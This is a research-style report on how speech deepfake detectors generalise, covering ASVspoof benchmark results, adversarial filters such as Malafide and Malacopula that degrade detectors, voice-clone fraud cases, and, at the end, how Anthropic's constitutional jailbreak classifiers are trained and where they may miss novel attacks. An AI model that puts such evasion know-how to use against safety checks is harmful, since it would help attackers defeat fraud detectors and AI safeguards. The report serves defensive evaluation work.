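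Some ASVspoof 5 participants asked whether real speech that has passed through a neural codec should count as spoofed. The challenge counts a recording as spoofed only if text-to-speech or voice-conversion software produced it, so a real person's voice remains genuine after Encodec. Codecfake, one of the 14 collections in the retraining experiment, consists of real speech rebuilt by neural codecs and labels it fake. No detector can fully satisfy both definitions, which probably explains part of the 22% to 37% EERs on Codecfake. The question will matter more to operators as neural codecs spread, because a detector that flags every trace of neural processing will block ordinary callers.

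### New attacks or new recordings?

The ASVspoof 5 data make it possible to look at attacks and codecs separately, because the organisers tested every attack with and without a codec, and treated the genuine speech in the same way. These are the AASIST baseline's EERs on some of the attacks:

| Attack | Without a codec | With a codec |
|---|---|---|
| A29, a recent text-to-speech system | 1.2% | 11.2% |
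| A24, voice conversion | 3.6% | 16.4% |
| A21, text-to-speech with a different vocoder | 6.6% | 20.5% |
| A28, the public version of YourTTS | 23.2% | 35.1% |
| A19, joined pieces of real speech | 62.6% | 59.3% |
| All 16 attacks | 25.3% | 30.6% |

A codec added between 10 and 14 percentage points to the EER on the first four attacks in the table and made little difference to A19, which the detector already got wrong. The EER ranged from about 1% to over 60% depending on the attack. For this detector, unfamiliar attacks were the bigger problem overall, but a codec was enough to make an easily detected attack difficult to detect.

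Comparisons across collections are harder to untangle. Müller, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Harder or Different?*, offer a way of splitting the gap between a detector's results on its own collection and on a new one. Suppose a detector has an EER of 2% on its own collection and 20% on a new one, and a copy trained on the new collection has 3% there. The total gap is 18 points. One point is "hardness", because even a detector with the right training does slightly worse on the new collection. The other 17 are "difference", because they disappear with the right training. In symbols, where A→B is the EER of a detector trained on A and tested on B:

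(old→new) − (old→old) = [(new→new) − (old→old)] + [(old→new) − (new→new)]

The first bracket on the right is hardness and the second is difference. The team applied this decomposition to four detectors trained on 2019 data, after removing the silence from the start and end of all recordings. On In-the-Wild, the total gap ranged from 30 to 78 points, and difference accounted for all of it. On the 2021 deepfake data, the gap ranged from 14 to 27 points, and difference accounted for almost all of it. The main exception was the smallest detector on the 2021 telephone data, where hardness made up 7 of 21 points.

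This is good evidence against the idea that newer fakes defeat detectors because they contain fewer flaws. But the team split each collection at random into training and test recordings, so the copy trained on the new collection was tested on attacks, and perhaps shortcuts, that were also in its training data. A small hardness figure therefore means that a detector can catch the new fakes after training on examples from the same source, not that it could catch them from general features of fake speech alone.

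The telephone data contain the same attack methods as the 2019 data, yet sending the recordings over phone and internet lines was enough to open a gap of 11 to 21 points. That is nearly as large as the gap of 14 to 27 points for the deepfake data, which had new attacks and new speakers. However, the four ASVspoof 5 detectors in the first table had about the same EERs on the 2021 telephone recordings as on the 2019 originals, probably because all four teams had added simulated noise, filtering or compression to their training recordings. Developers can simulate a telephone line in advance, but they have no comparable way to simulate a speech generator that does not yet exist.

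An unfamiliar source can also make a whole category of fake seem harder to detect than it is. *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?* (Ge, Wang and Yamagishi, 2026) tested detectors on mixtures of speech and background sounds, either of which could be fake. Every detector caught fake background sounds more reliably than fake speech. The team traced most of the gap to the fake speech coming from a source absent from the detectors' training data.

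### Thresholds that stop working

When an operator has to set the threshold in advance, two further things can go wrong.

The scores may be on the wrong scale, as they were for T45, the open-condition winner, which let every fake through at the preset threshold of −0.64. Replacing each score *y* with log(*y*/(1 − *y*)) fixed this. The formula turns 0.5 into 0, 0.9 into about 2.2 and 0.1 into about −2.2, so the preset threshold corresponds to an original score of about 0.34. Because the recordings stay in the same order, the formula changes the decisions but not the EER or minDCF.

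The fault affected many thresholds. Wang and colleagues varied the assumed share of fakes from 0.1% to 99.9% and calculated the weighted error at the threshold each share implies. Over much of that range, the original T45 did no better than a program that accepts everything or rejects everything. T27, the third-placed system with the calibrated scores, stayed useful over a much wider range.

Unfamiliar speech can also shift the scores, and changing their scale does not correct this. The winner of the 2021 deepfake task gave genuine speech from an unfamiliar collection scores as low as those of fakes. The retraining experiment may show the same problem. After training on ASVspoof 5 data, the detector had an average EER of 11.7% when each of the 14 collections had its own ideal threshold, but 15.2% when all shared one. Larger collections count for more in the shared figure, which may explain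 some of the increase. The rest would come from thresholds that suit one collection but not another. T27's calibration worked well on ASVspoof 5 recordings, but the cross-dataset results give only EERs, so they do not show whether its preset threshold would have worked elsewhere.

### Speech from the internet

In-the-Wild was the first widely used test of detectors on fakes that people had posted online. Müller and colleagues took the fakes from 219 clips whose makers openly presented them as deepfakes, such as a politician reading from a film script. They matched these with real speech by the same people in a similar style and with similar background noise. They then trained 12 types of detector on the 2019 data. The one that did best on the 2019 evaluation set had an EER of 1.2% there and 37.2% on In-the-Wild, where no detector had an EER below 33.9%.

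Many of the detectors did worse than chance, and one version had an error rate of 91%. A detector with an error rate that high has found a feature that separates real from fake speech very well, but it links the feature to the wrong label. Sound quality is one plausible cause. Genuine speech in the 2019 data was clean studio speech, so a detector that treated clean sound as a sign of authenticity would be more likely to label a genuine interview fake if it was recorded in a noisy room. This explanation is an inference that the study did not test.

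By 2025, training on more speech, and more varied speech, had nearly solved In-the-Wild, which adding 11 more attacks from the same studio had failed to do. In *Post-training for Deepfake Speech Detection*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) further trained pretrained speech models on 56,000 hours of genuine speech and 18,000 hours of synthetic, converted, restored or compressed speech, in over 100 languages. Their largest model had an EER of 1.23% on In-the-Wild, although none of its training data came from there. A separate rerun in *DetectZoo* (2026) gave 1.20%.

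The same models failed on more recent material. Deepfake-Eval-2024 contains 56.5 hours of audio in 42 languages, which social media users and visitors to a deepfake-checking site flagged as suspicious during 2024. Without training on any of this audio, Ge and colleagues obtained a best EER of 25.8% on it.

Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, had found worse results for three older open-source detectors. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine clip; guessing gives 0.5. The detectors' AUCs were between 0.99 and 1.00 on the 2019 evaluation data, but 0.43, 0.53 and 0.58 on the new clips. At its usual threshold, the detector with 0.58 labelled practically everything fake. Training the three detectors on 60% of the collection raised their accuracy on the rest to between 82% and 86%, and the best commercial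 detector reached 89%.

The collection behind these figures probably contains more hard cases than social media as a whole, because people tended to submit clips they could not judge for themselves. Where the source of a clip was unclear, the labellers called it fake only if it sounded implausible and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that this favours commercial detectors.

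Their error analysis suggests that recording conditions still mattered after the extra training. Accuracy was 18% lower on clips with background music, and the detectors missed many more fakes in those clips. Accuracy was about 7% lower on languages other than English and 8% lower on clips with background noise. But only a third of the errors involved music, and many had no cause the researchers could hear.

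Newer studies suggest the problem persists. *Trajectory Dynamics in Self-Supervised Learning Latent Space for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) plots how one of Ge and colleagues' models represents recordings internally. Genuine and fake speech form separate clusters for the 2019 and 2021 challenges, overlap partly for In-the-Wild and mix almost completely for Deepfake-Eval-2024. Where they mix, moving the threshold can reduce missed attacks only by increasing wrongful blocks, and vice versa. *ICLAD* (2026) likewise reports near-saturated results on scripted studio fakes but severe degradation on realistic ones.

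The test sets are also becoming outdated. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) points out that ASVspoof 2021, In-the-Wild and Deepfake-Eval-2024 all lack fakes from the newest text-to-speech designs of 2024 and 2025.

*Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) reports that nine of the 11 detectors that anyone can download had accuracies between 48% and 63% on the Podonos benchmark, where guessing would give about 50%. The paper promotes a commercial detector, so it has a conflict of interest, and it attributes the free detectors' low accuracy to outdated training data. Outdated data is probably part of the answer, but the ASVspoof 5 teams had recent training data, and their detectors still made errors on more than 10% of the recordings from 2015.

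## How quickly do voice attackers adapt?

Detectors can fall behind in two ways. Developers keep improving speech generators to please listeners, and a detector trained on older fakes may miss the new ones even though nobody set out to fool it. An attacker can also study a particular detector and alter the fakes to get past it. The ASVspoof challenges give dates for the first process, but the dates lag behind the improvements in generators. The challenges also show how much damage a deliberate attack can do, but not how long an attacker needs to develop one.

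### New generators

Five families of speech generator account for most of the change since 2015. WaveNet is a neural network that produces the sound wave one sample at a time. Tacotron turns text into a spectrogram, which a second program converts into sound. Zero-shot cloning copies a voice from a short recording without retraining on that voice. Diffusion models refine noise into speech step by step. Neural codec language models treat speech as a string of compressed codes and predict the next code, much as a chatbot predicts the next word.

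| Generator family | Publication | First ASVspoof test | Lag in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaveNet | 2016 | 2019 | 3 years |
| Tacotron | 2017 | 2019 | 2 years |
| Zero-shot cloning | 2018 | 2019, in an early form | 1 year |
| Diffusion (Grad-TTS) | 2021 | 2024 | 3 years |
| Neural codec language models | 2023, as a preprint | None so far | At least 3 years |

The last column shows how late the tests were, but not how fast criminals took up each method, since anyone can use a public generator on the day its developers release it. The delays had ordinary causes. The 2017 challenge covered only replay attacks, so it could not include WaveNet. The synthetic and converted speech in the 2021 challenge dated from 2020 or earlier. ASVspoof 5 then took 18 teams two and a half years to put together, according to Wang and colleagues' paper on the data.

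Individual systems were sometimes included in the challenges sooner than you would expect from the table. Two of the ready-made generators in ASVspoof 5, ZMM-TTS and XTTS, have papers from 2023 and 2024. XTTS is also the challenge's closest system to a neural codec language model, because it is partly built on the language model GPT-2. Otherwise, ASVspoof 5 uses neural codecs only to compress recordings.

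A newer generator is not necessarily harder to detect. XTTS sounded so natural that software that predicts listeners' ratings could not separate it from genuine speech (an EER of 49.6%), yet the AASIST baseline had an EER of 8.9% on it, its lowest on any of the 16 evaluation attacks. The newest methods were not the best at fooling speaker verifiers either. A diffusion-based voice converter raised the EER of the organisers' verifier to only 10.0%, the smallest effect of any evaluation attack, while the old MaryTTS program raised it to 49.8%.

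The challenge data also include a nearly controlled test of an upgrade. Attack A22 uses the same text-to-speech system as A10, from the development set, but with a newer vocoder, BigVGAN. On recordings without codecs, AASIST's EER rose from 7.2% on A10 to 8.1% on A22, and RawNet2's from 17.0% to 18.7%. The two sets have different speakers, so differences this small mean very little. By contrast, changing YourTTS's training data and its model of the speaker's voice came with a far larger rise in AASIST's errors. Generators therefore don't become harder to detect at a steady rate, because an upgrade may or may not happen to remove the traces that a detector relies on.

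The amount of the victim's speech an attacker needs has changed more consistently. Wang and colleagues note that the generators behind earlier challenges required extensive recordings of each target speaker. For ASVspoof 5 they modelled one attacker who secretly records about ten seconds of the victim's call, another who finds half a minute online, and a third who gathers 20 minutes from several sources. Of the 25 generators in the challenge, before any adversarial filtering, 22 were zero-shot. Needing less speech widens an attacker's choice of victims, which helps whether or not there is a detector to beat.

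### Attacks aimed at a detector

Speech developers know how to make a voice sound better, but making it harder to detect as fake is a different goal. The people who contributed fakes to ASVspoof 5 had only moderate success with it.

Contributors could test their fakes against stand-in detectors and a stand-in verifier, up to 500 recordings at a time, then adjust the generator and try again. Wang and colleagues plot results for three of the five contributors, and all three raised the stand-ins' error rates. But they call overall use of the stand-ins modest, probably because of the cost and because it is not obvious what to change. One contributor chose the version of a Tacotron 2 system that the stand-in detectors found hardest. That attack, A11, was still among the easiest to detect in the development set, with an EER of 4.8% for AASIST and 15.2% for RawNet2.

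Adversarial filters are a more direct method because they alter the finished fake and leave the generator unchanged. *Malafide* (Panariello, Ge and colleagues, 2023) introduced a filter that targets the spoofing detector. An attacker prepares one filter for a given type of fake and can then apply it to any recording of that type. In the paper's tests, the filter worsened detectors' results by an order of magnitude, even when the attacker had no access to the detector. A later filter, Malacopula, targets the speaker verifier instead by making the fake resemble the victim more closely in the verifier's representation of voices.

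ASVspoof 5 included three attacks that used Malafide, three that used Malacopula and one that used both. The table compares the original fakes with the filtered ones, using only recordings that had not gone through a codec. A higher verifier EER means the fakes pass as the victim more often. The last column gives the EER for the naturalness software, where a low value means the fakes sound noticeably worse than genuine speech.

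| Filter and original fake | Verifier EER | RawNet2 EER | AASIST EER | Naturalness EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malafide on A17 (ZMM-TTS) | 37.4% → 22.0% | 14.5% → 53.2% | 8.3% → 52.2% | 23.0% → 1.5% |
| Malafide on A09 (text-to-speech) | 17.0% → 13.3% | 16.8% → 25.1% | 7.1% → 30.0% | 23.8% → 2.5% |
| Malafide on A12 (spliced speech) | 37.1% → 27.2% | 78.9% → 48.5% | 78.9% → 30.7% | 1.8% → 0.1% |
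| Malacopula on A26 (voice conversion) | 6.0% → 23.4% | 36.3% → 37.9% | 20.0% → 22.9% | 6.8% → 0.1% |
| Malacopula on A22 (text-to-speech) | 13.7% → 28.4% | 18.7% → 32.4% | 8.1% → 24.1% | 13.3% → 0.6% |
| Malacopula on A25 (voice conversion) | 3.5% → 17.0% | 20.5% → 29.6% | 9.8% → 16.0% | 1.7% → 0.0% |
| Both on A17 | 37.4% → 33.4% | 14.5% → 41.8% | 8.3% → 43.8% | 23.0% → 0.3% |

The Malafide filter reduced AASIST to guessing on A17, a type of fake speech it had previously caught quite reliably. The filter had been tuned against AASIST's design, so this is close to a worst case. But RawNet2 did equally badly, even though the filter had not been tuned against it. That is a bad sign for anyone relying on a detector's secrecy for protection, although both baselines had trained on the same recordings, and an attack may transfer less easily to a commercial detector trained on its own data.

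The filter made the A12 fakes easier to detect, perhaps because it added artifacts of its own. Both detectors were already doing worse than chance on the original fakes, so there was little room to make them harder to detect.

The filtering that fooled the detector also degraded the fakes. In ASVspoof 5, Malafide preserved neither the quality of the speech nor the speaker's voice very well, although Panariello and colleagues describe it as preserving both. All three filtered fakes resembled the victim less than the unfiltered versions did, and the naturalness software separated them from genuine speech almost perfectly. The organisers listened to some of the filtered recordings and also found the quality comparatively poor.

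Loss of resemblance to the target speaker matters wherever the attacker also has to pass a verifier. One baseline combined the organisers' verifier with AASIST, and its cost on A17 fell from 0.85 to 0.53 once Malafide had altered the fakes, so the attack did less harm even though it had beaten the detector. However, this baseline got little useful information from its detector and so relied heavily on the verifier. For a second baseline, a single network trained to do both jobs, the cost on the same fakes doubled from 0.20 to 0.40. Adding Malacopula restores much of the lost resemblance, as the last row of the table shows, but leaves almost none of the natural sound.

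The competing teams had not seen the filters in training. In the closed condition, Wang and colleagues found that Malafide substantially raised the detection cost on A17 for the better half of the entries. Malacopula on A26 and the two filters together on A17 raised it less. But the winning system's detection cost fell on these last two attacks. The most likely explanation, though only a guess, is that it picked up traces left by the filters, which the naturalness results suggest are not subtle. An attack tuned to one detector can evidently make the fake easier for another to detect.

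Malacopula did more harm in the separate task that combined detection with speaker verification, as expected of a filter aimed at the verifier. In that task's closed condition, the median cost for the better half of the entries rose by more than 0.1 on the same two attacks.

Filtered fakes were generally still harder to detect than ordinary ones when detectors used pretrained speech models, but the gap was considerably smaller. This agrees with Panariello and colleagues, who found that systems combining such a detector with a verifier resisted attack better, even when the attacker had full access to them. The ASVspoof 5 result is weaker evidence because nobody tuned a filter against the teams' pretrained detectors. It shows that an attack built for AASIST did not transfer very well to a quite different kind of detector.

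### Why the challenges cannot time an attacker

The organisers fix the attacks in advance, so only the defenders can adapt during a challenge. In a trial phase of ASVspoof 5, Wang and colleagues let each team submit scores up to four times a day and see its results on part of the evaluation set, but the people who had contributed the fakes could not revise them in response.

Outside a competition, the attacker has the advantage. A bank installs a detector and leaves it in place for months, and a caller who fails can try a different fake against it the next day. The challenges provide little evidence about how soon that caller would succeed.

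Earlier editions of ASVspoof are even less informative about how quickly attackers adapt. Before ASVspoof 5, the organisers checked only that the fakes could fool a speaker verifier, and contributors had no stand-in detector to practise on. A rise in error between two editions therefore does not show that attackers learned from the previous round. We also cannot infer much about criminals from the short interval between the Malafide filter's publication in June 2023 and its use in the 2024 challenge, because some of the researchers who invented the filter also organised the challenge.

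Measuring how quickly attackers adapt would require them to work against a detector already in service while someone records the number of attempts and days before their first reliable success. Researchers have run roughly this kind of test on the guards of AI chatbots, but none of the five ASVspoof challenges did. The stand-in trials do not measure speed either, because Wang and colleagues report them by round, with no elapsed time.

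### Voice fraud outside the laboratory

Crime figures might show whether real attackers get past detectors, but the official ones are too coarse. The FBI first counted AI-related fraud separately in its report for 2025, so there is no trend to examine yet. It received 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893 million out of nearly $21 billion for all cyber-enabled crime, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026).

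Most of that money has no clear link to cloned voices. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* attributes $632 million of the total to investment scams, which leaves $261 million for everything else. The FBI's category also includes fake profiles, forged identity documents and bogus videos. AARP, an American organisation for older people, mentions cloned voices in "family in distress" calls as one part of that category but gives no separate figure for them.

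The FBI warns that its total may be too low. The count relies on complaints that mention AI, so it will miss victims who never realised the voice was synthetic. India has no national figure for voice-clone fraud, as Seth (2026) points out in *When your voice is no longer proof*, although its government recorded about 2.8 million cyber-fraud complaints in 2025.

Attackers' methods are clearer in individual cases. In Seth's main example, a 67-year-old man in Kolkata took a call from someone who sounded like an acquaintance, heard that a relative was in hospital, and sent 95,990 rupees within an hour. The largest recent case began in February 2026 at Fideuram, the private banking arm of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. According to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), which relies on two unnamed sources, Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp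 message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive. He then received a call in the cloned voice of a senior lawyer and had his finance department send €95 million abroad.

Reuters mentions no automated voice check in the Fideuram fraud, and Seth mentions none in the Kolkata one. The criminals had to convince a person rather than get past a spoofing detector. Irregularities in the transfers eventually raised the alarm at Fideuram, and the bank recovered about €53 million.

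These cases look more like criminals avoiding detectors than getting past them unnoticed, but the criminals may not be avoiding them deliberately. Deceiving people may pay better whether or not there are detectors. A chairman can order a payment of €95 million, but a fraudster who passed a customer's voice check probably could not. The filters' side effects would also discourage criminals from using them, since a fake that sounds unnatural is of little use on a call to someone's family.

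Some attacks are also more likely to come to light than others. People who are deceived complain to the police or talk to a newspaper, but when a cloned voice gets past a bank's software, the only record may be inside the bank, if anyone notices at all. In *Voice cloning e banche* (2026), an article in the Italian financial newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, banks explain their countermeasures against improper access with cloned voices. But a description of countermeasures doesn't show how many fakes got through, and none of the official figures above separates those out.

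Even if banks published their losses from fraud that gets past their voice checks, low figures would be hard to interpret while attackers have easier targets. They could mean that the detectors work, or that few skilled attackers have tried to fool them. If phone companies began screening ordinary calls for synthetic speech, the people who now use it to deceive families and executives would have a reason to work on evasion, and past fraud figures would be a poor guide to how quickly they would succeed.

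## How quickly do spoofing detectors catch up?

The ASVspoof organisers introduce new attacks with each challenge, but the old test sets remain available, and researchers keep testing new detectors on them. The fall in the best published error on a fixed set is a rough measure of how fast defenders improve. On the 2021 deepfake set, the best error fell by four-fifths in about seven months and then much more slowly.

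### The 2021 deepfake test

The winning EER in the mid-2021 challenge was 15.64%. Later detectors that kept conventional sound features improved little on this. *ASVspoof 2021* lists one at 14.27%. The large drop came from pretrained speech models. In *Automatic speaker verification spoofing and deepfake detection using wav2vec 2.0*, Tak, Todisco and colleagues (2022) replaced the first layer of the AASIST detector with XLS-R, a model pretrained on genuine speech in 128 languages, and trained the combination on the same six attacks from 2019 that the challenge teams had used. By February 2022 they had an EER of 2.85%.

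They also measured the effect of each change. AASIST alone had an EER of 21.06%, and adding XLS-R cut this to 7.69%. A better way of summarising the features over time and frequency reduced it to 4.57%, and adding artificial noise to the training recordings reduced it to 2.85%. Neither of the last two changes helped the original AASIST, so their benefit seems to have depended on the pretrained model.

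XLS-R had come out only three months earlier, and its developers had built it for general speech processing. The defenders caught up quickly because another field had just produced a model they could use, so they cannot count on catching up as quickly again.

Later detectors improved much less. *XLSR-Mamba* (2024) put a different classifier on top of the same pretrained model and had an EER of 1.88%. *DuRe-ST* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used another classifier and had an EER of 2.04%. Two other projects used more labelled speech. Wang and colleagues reached 1.80% by training on three ASVspoof sets, and *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* reports 0.63%. The table also gives each detector's EER on the 2021 telephone set.

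| Date | Detector | Labelled training speech | Deepfake EER | Telephone EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | Challenge winner | 2019 | 15.64% | 1.32% |
| February 2022 | Tak and colleagues | 2019 | 2.85% | 0.82% |
| November 2024 | *XLSR-Mamba* | 2019 | 1.88% | 0.93% |
| July 2025 | *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* | A wider mix | 0.63% | 3.75% |
| 2026 | Wang and colleagues | 2015, 2019 and ASVspoof 5 | 1.80% | 7.28% |
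| October 2026 | Li and colleagues | 2019 | 2.04% | 0.93% |

If an error falls from *a* to *b* in *t* months, the time it takes to halve is *t* × log 2 / log(*a*/*b*). The error fell from 15.64% to 2.85% in seven months, halving about every three months. It took another 33 months to reach 1.88%, a halving time of more than four and a half years. No later detector in the table that used only the 2019 labels has done better. The average halving time over the whole period, from 15.64% to Wang and colleagues' 1.80%, is about 18 months, but progress was much faster than that in the first seven months and much slower afterwards.

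The pace differs on other fixed sets. On In-the-Wild, the best EER fell from 33.9% in 2022 to 1.23% in 2025, halving about every eight months. On the telephone set, no later detector in the table beat the 0.82% from 2022.

One reason for the slowdown may be that teams are building similar detectors. Wang and colleagues found that the leading ASVspoof 5 entries had similar core designs, and suggest that innovation in those designs may be reaching a bottleneck.

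### Why the published scores flatter

The labels for the 2021 set are public, so researchers can score as many versions of a detector as they like and publish the best. They can overfit the test this way without training on it.

Tak and colleagues used the type of artificial noise already known to work best on the deepfake set, and their EER there was 2.85%. With the type that works best on the telephone set, it was 6.64%. An operator facing unfamiliar recordings wouldn't know which to pick. Li and colleagues also trained separate copies of their detector with different noise for different tests.

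Chance in training also affects these results. Tak and colleagues trained their detector three times from different random starting points. Their best error was 2.85% and their average was 3.69%, a gap about as large as the whole improvement from 2.85% to Li and colleagues' 2.04% more than four years later. If we measure from the average instead, *XLSR-Mamba* halved the error in a little under three years, so even the slow halving time is very uncertain.

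Reproductions can also have higher error rates than the published result. The baseline in *Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters* (2026) used a recipe close to Tak and colleagues' and had an EER of 1.58% on the telephone set, almost twice their published 0.82%. The two recipes were not identical, so the difference may not be due to chance alone.

The 0.63% EER on the main deepfake set also calls for caution because the detector may have relied partly on silence, the same shortcut as in the 2019 data. Its EER was 3.88% on a hidden part of the 2021 data from which the organisers had removed the silences. The organisers could also separate the fakes from the familiar collection's genuine speech by the proportion of silence alone, with an EER of about 10%.

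A low error rate on the deepfake set doesn't guarantee a low one on its sister test, the telephone set. Wang and colleagues' detector, whose training sets contained no telephone calls, had an EER of 7.28% there, more than five times the 2021 winner's.

### Speech made with neural codecs

In the second example, researchers collected samples of the kind of speech that detectors get wrong. In Wang and colleagues' retraining experiment, the detector's EER on Codecfake was between 22% and 37% with every combination of ASVspoof training sets.

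*The Codecfake Dataset and Countermeasures for the Universally Detection of Deepfake Audio* (2024) introduced the collection. Its team ran about 132,000 genuine recordings, in English and Chinese, through seven neural codecs and labelled the results fake. Six of the codecs supplied training data, and the seventh appeared only in the test. The team then trained one detector design, XLS-R with AASIST, on different data:

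| Training data | 2019 test | Average of seven codecs | Seventh codec | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 only | 0.12% | 41.58% | 45.80% | 23.71% |
| Codecfake only | 3.81% | 0.18% | 0.88% | 9.61% |
| Both | 0.63% | 0.12% | 0.63% | 7.18% |
| Both, with a modified training method | 0.31% | 0.08% | 0.43% | 4.69% |

Training on codec speech almost eliminated the failure, even on the codec left out of training, but it raised the error on the 2019 fakes about thirtyfold. Training on both kinds of speech reversed most of that increase. The modified method, which includes both kinds in every training batch, reversed more of it.

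The 0.88% EER on the unseen codec came from the best of four designs. The other three had EERs of 5.2%, 15.3% and 30.9%. Combining old and new data can increase errors. When the team added the 2019 data, the 5.2% design, which joined XLS-R to a simpler classifier, rose to 34.6% on that codec. After training on English alone, the best design had an EER of 1.1% on the unseen codec in English but 14.6% in Chinese.

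Some of the improvement may have little to do with codecs. The Codecfake training set has about 106,000 genuine recordings, while the 2019 set has 2,580. The team found that the detector trained on 2019 data labelled many genuine recordings as fake. That was also the main fault in the 2021 deepfake task, and training on a wider range of genuine speech would help with it whatever fakes the training set contained.

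Attackers don't gain much by passing a real recording through a codec. A more realistic threat is VALL-E, a neural codec language model that generates new sentences in a copied voice. The detector trained only on 2019 data had an EER of 0.23% on VALL-E speech, and training on Codecfake didn't change that. *CodecFake* (2024), a separate project with almost the same name, reports 0.4% on VALL-E after codec training. The first project's test was fairly easy because it used a public version of VALL-E at its default settings and genuine speech from the same source as the 2019 data. Still, the result suggests that the 42% failure greatly overstated the danger from this kind of generator.

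Codecfake can't show whether the repair makes a detector block genuine callers who use neural codecs, because it labels all codec-processed speech fake.

### Ways to shorten the delay

VALL-E appeared in January 2023 and Codecfake in May 2024. For most of those 16 months, no one had published a large collection of examples of the new attack, but retraining took only ten passes through the data. Methods for catching up faster therefore try to use fewer examples, or none.

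Augmentation needs none, because developers distort their existing training recordings so that the detector stops relying on clean sound. Tak and colleagues' noise tool adds filtering, clicks and hiss during training. On calls through an ordinary telephone network, it cut their detector's EER from 7.84% to 0.56%, although the detector had never trained on a telephone call. But developers have to guess the right distortion. On the deepfake set, the type suited to telephones only lowered the average EER from 7.70% to 7.32%.

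Few-shot adaptation adjusts a trained detector using a handful of examples of a new kind of fake, so a bank could in principle update its detector after catching the first few recordings. But recordings from one source share a microphone or a room as well as a speech generator, and the detector may learn to recognise the microphone or room instead of the generator.

Continual learning updates a detector for each new attack while protecting what it learned before. One way is to mix some old recordings into each update, and another is to limit changes to the parts of the network that matter most for old attacks. Codecfake trained each detector from scratch, so its results don't test continual learning directly, but the rise in error from 0.12% to 3.81% on the 2019 fakes shows how much worse a detector can do on old attacks when new examples replace old ones in training.

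Developers can also update detectors with less computation. They can train low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, and leave the large pretrained model unchanged, or they can prune the training data. Wang and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Combei and colleagues that kept the most typical or most varied recordings, or dropped outliers and recordings that were ambiguous to the detector. Detectors trained on the pruned sets matched or outperformed those trained on the full set, and were better at detecting unseen attacks.

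### How much reaches the next attack?

Li and colleagues compare newer designs with Tak and colleagues' on other collections as well, so their figures allow a rough answer. All the detectors in the table were trained on the 2019 set and use the same pretrained model. The falls in the last row are calculated from their EERs.

| Test set | Tak and colleagues' design | *XLSR-Mamba* | *DuRe-ST*, version 1 | *DuRe-ST*, version 2 |
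|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 deepfake | 3.69% | 1.88% | 2.04% | 2.71% |
| In-the-Wild | 11.19% | 6.70% | 8.56% | 6.53% |
| Fake-or-Real | 7.46% | 6.71% | 8.22% | 5.48% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 16.24% | 14.40% | 16.10% | 13.84% |
| DFADD | 15.10% | 11.81% | 8.36% | 10.45% |
| Average fall on the last four | – | 21% | 15% | 28% |

*XLSR-Mamba* cut the error on the 2021 set by 49%, but by only 21% on average elsewhere. The first version of *DuRe-ST* cut it by 45% and 15% respectively. These two detectors did best on the 2021 set, and about 33% to 43% of their proportional gain there carried over. On ASVspoof 5, the first version of *DuRe-ST* was hardly better than the 2022 design.

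The second version, however, cut the error by 27% on the 2021 set and by 28% on the other collections, so its full gain held on data outside the 2021 set. A developer who chose by the 2021 score would have picked the first version, which did worse on three of the other four. But this comparison also somewhat favours the second version, because we know which one did better only after seeing the results.

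These collections differ from the 2021 set in their recordings as well as their attacks. Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025), in *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize*, tried to separate the effects of these differences by pairing fakes from more than 160 sources with nine collections of genuine speech and grouping the results by the year the fakes were released. The detector's errors were low for fakes from 2019 and 2021, modest for 2022 and much higher for 2024, especially against genuine speech from meetings, interviews and social media. The comparison between years is imperfect because different research groups made the fakes for different years. One collection also includes recordings in which only part of the speech is fake, which are harder to detect for reasons unrelated to their year.

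Berisha and colleagues argue that defenders can't win by collecting more data. With ten microphones, ten codecs and ten generators there are 1,000 combinations to cover, and an eleventh generator adds another 100. They call the growing shortfall "coverage debt". Taken literally, this overstates the problem, because a detector doesn't need examples of every combination. Tak and colleagues' detector was trained on clean recordings of six attacks and still made few errors on more than 100 attacks in compressed speech. The argument is stronger when an attacker can search for the combinations a detector handles badly, because a low average error rate is then little protection.

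The largest gains came from broader pretraining and more varied genuine speech, which helped detectors catch attacks absent from their training data. Much of the later progress seems closer to fixing known failures. The survey *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) still ranks unseen generation methods as the field's hardest problem, even when the speech they produce is poor. The models that nearly solved In-the-Wild still did badly on the newer clips in Deepfake-Eval-2024.

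## How well do jailbreak classifiers hold up in tests?

Retraining a spoofing detector is quick once somebody has collected examples of a new attack, but collecting them can take more than a year. Developers of jailbreak classifiers can get examples faster, because a language model can write harmful requests, harmful answers and jailbreaks for them. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers depend on such generated examples, and the company has published detailed tests of several versions.

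### Training from written rules

The constitution is a list of plain-English rules for what the chatbot may and may not help with. In Sharma and colleagues' chemical weapons example, forbidden topics include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while permitted topics include high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. The team found the list of permitted topics essential for limiting wrongful blocks.

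A language model with no training in refusal then writes requests and answers on every topic in the constitution. The team makes more examples by translating and rephrasing these and by applying known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once. It also gives the model descriptions of known techniques and asks it to devise new attacks. The team then adds many harmless exchanges and fine-tunes language models to tell harmful content from harmless content.

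The original system used two of these models, one to classify inputs and one to classify outputs. After every token, the output classifier predicted whether the finished answer would be harmful. Detection improved with larger classifiers, more training data and more varied transformations.

When a new threat appears, the developers can edit the rules and generate fresh data without waiting for real attacks. We can infer that this approach is probably limited, because a model working from descriptions of known techniques will mostly produce variations on them. The training data can therefore still miss an attack based on a new idea.

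### Tests of the original classifiers

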